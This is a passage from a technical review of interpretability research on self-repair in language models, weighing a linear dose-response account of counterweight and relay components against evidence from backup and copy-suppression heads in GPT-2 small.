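Here "own" is the contribution at a dose of 0, and the slope γ measures how strongly the direction responds to the core. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, since it contributes less as the core's signal gets stronger, and one with a positive slope is a relay.

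In the worked example, the cleanup head and the proportional backup head are both counterweights with almost the same slope (−1.6 and −1.5, respectively), but their own contributions are 0 and +1.5. The amplification head, which adds half of whatever the writer adds, is a relay with a slope of +1.

Of the 81 later directions that the core could affect, 68 had a reliable slope, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Seven of the remaining 13 had slopes close to zero, and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance. Ahmad and colleagues warn that the ratio of counterweights to relays depends on how they selected the directions, since they included only those with a readable meaning.

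Only 18 of the 68 belonged to attention heads, and 16 of those were counterweights. MLP neurons made up nearly all the rest and typically had much larger slopes, so the main experiment is mostly evidence about neurons.

### How straight are the lines?

The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +½ and −½. The lines explained 65% (in Mistral) to 91% (in Llama) of the variance at these new doses. The median error was 9% of a direction's full range.

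If a direction had stayed at its resting value until the signal fell below some level and then jumped, the fit would not have been this good. But the study fitted averages over hundreds of statement pairs, and an average could rise smoothly even if a component switched on at a different dose for each pair. The good fit is therefore evidence against a threshold shared by all prompts, but weaker evidence about what happens on any one prompt.

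The half doses also lie between doses that Ahmad and colleagues had already measured, so almost any smooth curve would predict them well. A quadratic curve through the same three points had about one sixth of the line's squared error. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not favour a straight line over other smooth curves. But the bend is small, and allowing for it changed the typical slope by less than its margin of error. The responses level off beyond a dose of −1, so the researchers claim the law only for doses between −1 and +1.

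The weights partly predict how steep a slope is. The researchers compared the vector the core writes with the weights through which each later direction reads the residual stream. The better the two matched, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This supports the claim that the response is built into the network rather than created by the ablation. However, the match does not show whether a direction is a counterweight or a relay, and it predicts the size of a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope.

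The untuned base versions of the four models showed the same responses, so instruction tuning did not create them.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in contribution, and often it would have pushed the contribution in the opposite direction. The check covered one prominent neuron in each of three models, and it applies only to swapping the core's activation. Deleting a large output tends to shorten the residual stream, but a swap puts another output in its place, so the result is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's finding that normalisation causes a substantial part of self-repair after an ablation.

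### Opposing the signal and opposing the answer

Ahmad and colleagues describe self-repair as the release of opposition that was already there. A negative slope shows that a direction opposes the core's signal, meaning it contributes less when the signal is stronger. The slope alone does not show whether the direction was lowering the right answer's score in the intact model, which depends on its contribution at a dose of +1 (own + γ).

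The fitted lines include both cases. The table gives four counterweights, averaged over true and false statements.

| Counterweight | Slope | Contribution in the intact model | Contribution at a dose of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 27, neuron 13033 | −1.16 | −2.95 | −1.79 |
| Mistral, layer 31, neuron 8773 | −0.40 | −0.79 | −0.39 |
| Mistral, layer 24, neuron 4907 | −0.09 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| Mistral, layer 22, part of head 20 | −0.08 | +0.22 | +0.30 |

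The Qwen neuron and the neuron in Mistral's layer 31 fit the release account well. Both oppose the right verdict in the intact model and still oppose it, but less strongly, when the core's signal is gone. The neuron in layer 24 behaves like a backup. It contributes almost nothing in the intact model and supports the right verdict once the signal is gone. The part of head 20 supports the right verdict in the intact model and supports it more without the signal, although the line fits this part only loosely.

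A proportional backup can, in a sense, also count as standing opposition. In the worked example, it contributes a constant +1.5 of support minus 1.5 times the dose. These terms cancel in the intact model, and removing the signal leaves the +1.5. The law describes both this backup and a cleanup head with a negative slope, but removing the signal affects them differently. The signal was suppressing the backup head, so removing it gives the right answer support that it did not have before. With a cleanup head, the signal was causing opposition to the right answer, and removing it ends that opposition.

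Removing the core's signal also leaves much of a typical direction's behaviour unchanged. The core supplied a median of 39% of the intact contribution across the 47 directions where that contribution was clear enough to calculate a share.

The paper emphasises that its most prominent counterweights go from opposing the right verdict to supporting it. Summed over true and false statements, the Qwen neuron's effect goes from −5.7 to +8.7. But the +8.7 is for a dose of −7, at which the core signals the wrong answer seven times as strongly as it normally signals the right one. At −1 the neuron still opposes the right verdict. Ablation is closer to a dose of 0 than to −7, so this reversal is weak evidence of what happens when a researcher removes a head.

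### Ten heads in GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the IOI task, using heads that Wang and colleagues had classified. They used 300 pairs of prompts. Each pair used the same sentence with the two names swapped, so that "Mary" was right in one and "John" in the other. The core was two of the three name movers, L9H6 and L9H9. Ten of the circuit's heads are in layers 10 and 11, so changes to the core can affect what they read.

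| Head | Role | Slope | Followed the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| L11H2 | Documented backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| L10H2 | Documented backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| L11H6 | Not on the original list of backups | −0.058 | Yes |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| L11H10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No, curved |
| L11H9 | Documented backup | −0.018 | Yes |
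| L10H10 | Documented backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| L10H6 | Documented backup | −0.012 | No, flat |
| L10H1 | Documented backup | −0.004 | No, flat |

All seven heads that followed the law were counterweights. Four of them are among the eight backups that Wang and colleagues documented. Ahmad and colleagues also label L11H6 a backup, but it is not one of those eight.

L10H7, which researchers already knew to be a copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, about seven times that of L11H2 and more than three times the combined slope of the four responding backups. It is therefore the strongest case of standing opposition in this circuit.

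The word "counterweight" is a poor guide to a head's role. L10H0, for example, is one of the three heads that contribute most to the right name in the intact model, and its slope is negative because it contributes even more when the other two name movers weaken.

Of the three heads that did not follow the law, L10H1 and L10H6 did not measurably respond. L11H10 responded, but its contribution fell and then rose as the dose changed. The researchers traced this to L10H7, a head that L11H10 reads from and that was also changing. When they varied L10H7 together with the two name movers, L11H10's response became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled.

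As a control, the researchers tested 12 heads that the core could not affect because they are in layer 9 or earlier. None had a reliable slope. This result is somewhat fragile, since leaving out the intact dose makes one of the 12 pass the test and two of the ten later heads fail it. All ten later heads pass under the version of the measurement used for the true-or-false task. The broad pattern holds across these analyses, but the count of seven depends on which one is used.

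Among the ten heads, the slopes were steeper where the core's output matched a head's query weights more closely (a rank correlation of 0.82), but they had no clear relation to the match with key and value weights. Name movers therefore seem to act on these heads mainly by changing where those heads attend, as *Copy Suppression* also found. This is consistent with either a suppressing head that attends less to "Mary" once the name movers are gone or a backup head that attends to "Mary" more.

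### The same heads after a full knockout

Some of the evidence against pure release comes from direct effects. Gong and colleagues found that the documented backups, as a group, already supported the right name in the intact model, so on balance they were neither dormant nor opposing it. Their support roughly tripled after the knockout.

This does not quite contradict Ahmad and colleagues, who measure total effects. A backup head in layer 10 can write in favour of "Mary" and still have a total effect that is near zero or negative, if a suppressing head in layer 11 responds to its output. For example, if a head contributes +0.3 directly but triggers −0.4 of extra suppression, its total effect is −0.1, so it counts as helpful by direct effect but harmful by total effect.

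Vaidyanathan and colleagues provide a better comparison because they also measured total effects. They replaced each head's output with the output it produces on a prompt containing three unrelated names, first in the intact model and then with all three name movers replaced as well. The table shows how much each of three heads raised the logit difference.

| Head | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
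|---|---|---|---|
| L10H7 | −1.25 | +0.27 | +1.52 |
| L11H2 | −0.36 | +0.24 | +0.60 |
| L10H2 | +0.05 | +0.31 | +0.26 |

L10H7 changes by 1.52, of which only 0.27 is new support for the right name and the rest is reduced opposition. L11H2's change consists of 0.36 of reduced opposition and 0.24 of new support. L10H2 was not opposing the right name, so its whole change is new support. It fits the usual idea of a backup head well, although it is one of the seven counterweights.

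The effects of L10H6 and L11H9 rose by 0.10 and 0.07. L10H1, L10H10 and L9H0 resemble name movers, but their effects changed by at most 0.02, so by this measure they don't take over when the name movers fail.

The two studies mostly agree about which heads respond. Of the heads both studies measured, the three with the steepest slopes (L10H7, L11H2 and L10H2) also changed most after the knockout, in the same order. The studies disagree about how to describe the response. "Releasing opposition" is accurate for L10H7 and partly accurate for L11H2, but not for L10H2.

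The evidence from GPT-2 small favours a gradual response. Neither set of results supports a sharp switch, and the backups also became more important gradually as Gong and colleagues removed more of the name movers. The gradual response could reflect reduced opposition, new support or both.

### Interaction effects

A head's measured effect can also depend on whether a researcher removes its output on the original prompt or restores it on a corrupted one, as in the tests for OR gates. If the effect did not depend on the rest of the model, the two results would be equal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that, in general,

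effect of removing = effect of restoring + interaction.

The interaction can be very large, as with the name mover L9H9, where it was −2.28. Restoring this head's output raised the logit difference by 2.58, but removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.29. L9H9 therefore ranks first in the model by the effect of restoring each head, but twelfth by the effect of removing it.

The gap for L9H9 means that the rest of the model does not respond to it at one fixed rate in every context. If every later head responded at a fixed rate, there would be no interaction. In the worked example, a cleanup head always writes −0.8 times the signal, so the writer's net effect is 0.4 whether the researcher removes or restores the writer.

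Backup and copy suppression would both produce a gap of this kind, so the interaction alone cannot distinguish between them. If there is backup, other heads can supply "Mary" when L9H9 fails on the original prompt. On the corrupted prompt those heads are copying other names, so restoring L9H9 adds its full contribution. Copy suppression would produce a gap because the corrupted prompt contains three unrelated names, which leaves a suppressing head with no earlier "Mary" to attend to.

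Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can be no larger than the product of three quantities: how much the head's output changes between the two prompts, how much everything that bypasses the head changes, and the curvature of the rest of the model's response. If that response is linear, the interaction is zero.

The first two quantities stay small when the prompts are similar. In GPT-2 small, when the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, the ranking of heads from removing them and the ranking from restoring them had a correlation of only 0.51. When the corrupted prompt had the two names swapped instead, the correlation rose to 0.92.

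Ahmad and colleagues swapped names in their IOI test and used statements that differ in a single fact in their main experiment. These careful controls isolate the signal of interest, but a model's response is also most likely to look linear under these conditions. Replacing the name movers' output with a mean, zeros or output from an unrelated text changes the model's activations more, so the same linear relationship may not hold.

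Heads can also interact in the opposite way to backup. Removing all the heads outside the 26-head IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was working, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been removed. The outside heads were therefore helping while the circuit worked and pushing towards the wrong name once it was gone. Ahmad and colleagues found no relays among the ten heads they could test, but the heads outside the circuit, as a group, behave more like relays than counterweights.

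### What the dose cannot detect

Any replacement for a neuron's activation lies on the dose scale, because the activation is a single number. But an attention head's output is a vector, and most replacements for it lie off the line that joins its outputs on two prompts. In the IOI test, a dose of 0 sets the name movers' outputs to the average of an output that copies "Mary" and an output that copies "John". The name movers therefore still write names at that dose, whereas zeroing their outputs removes everything they write.

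This could matter a great deal for backup heads. *Copy Suppression* found that most of them respond mainly to some unidentified part of the name movers' output, not to the part that specifies which name to predict. That signal might be the position of the right name, or whether some head has already copied a name. Both are the same in the two prompts of a pair, since only the names change places. Varying the dose would then not change the signal, and a backup head that depends on it would have a slope of about zero.

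L10H6 may be such a head. It showed no measurable response to the dose, which affected only two of the three name movers, but its total effect rose when Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three. A lack of response to the dose is therefore weak evidence that a head is not a backup.

In their main text, Ahmad and colleagues describe the backup reported in GPT-2 small as the release of a response that is already active in the intact model. They are more cautious in their appendices, where they say that nothing in their results rules out "genuine gating", in which a component has almost no coupling to the signal in the intact model and activates only after an ablation. They also present it as a conjecture that their account applies to tasks other than the two they tested. Both tests read the model's answer at a single token, so the longer answers that models usually write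 remain untested.

A more decisive experiment would reduce the name movers' whole output towards zero in small steps, including the part the two prompts share. At each step, it would record for each prompt every later head's attention to the right name and its direct contribution. A suppressing head's contribution would start negative and rise towards zero as its attention to the right name fell. A backup head's contribution would start near zero and become positive as its attention to the right name grew, and the results for individual prompts would show whether that rise was gradual or sudden.
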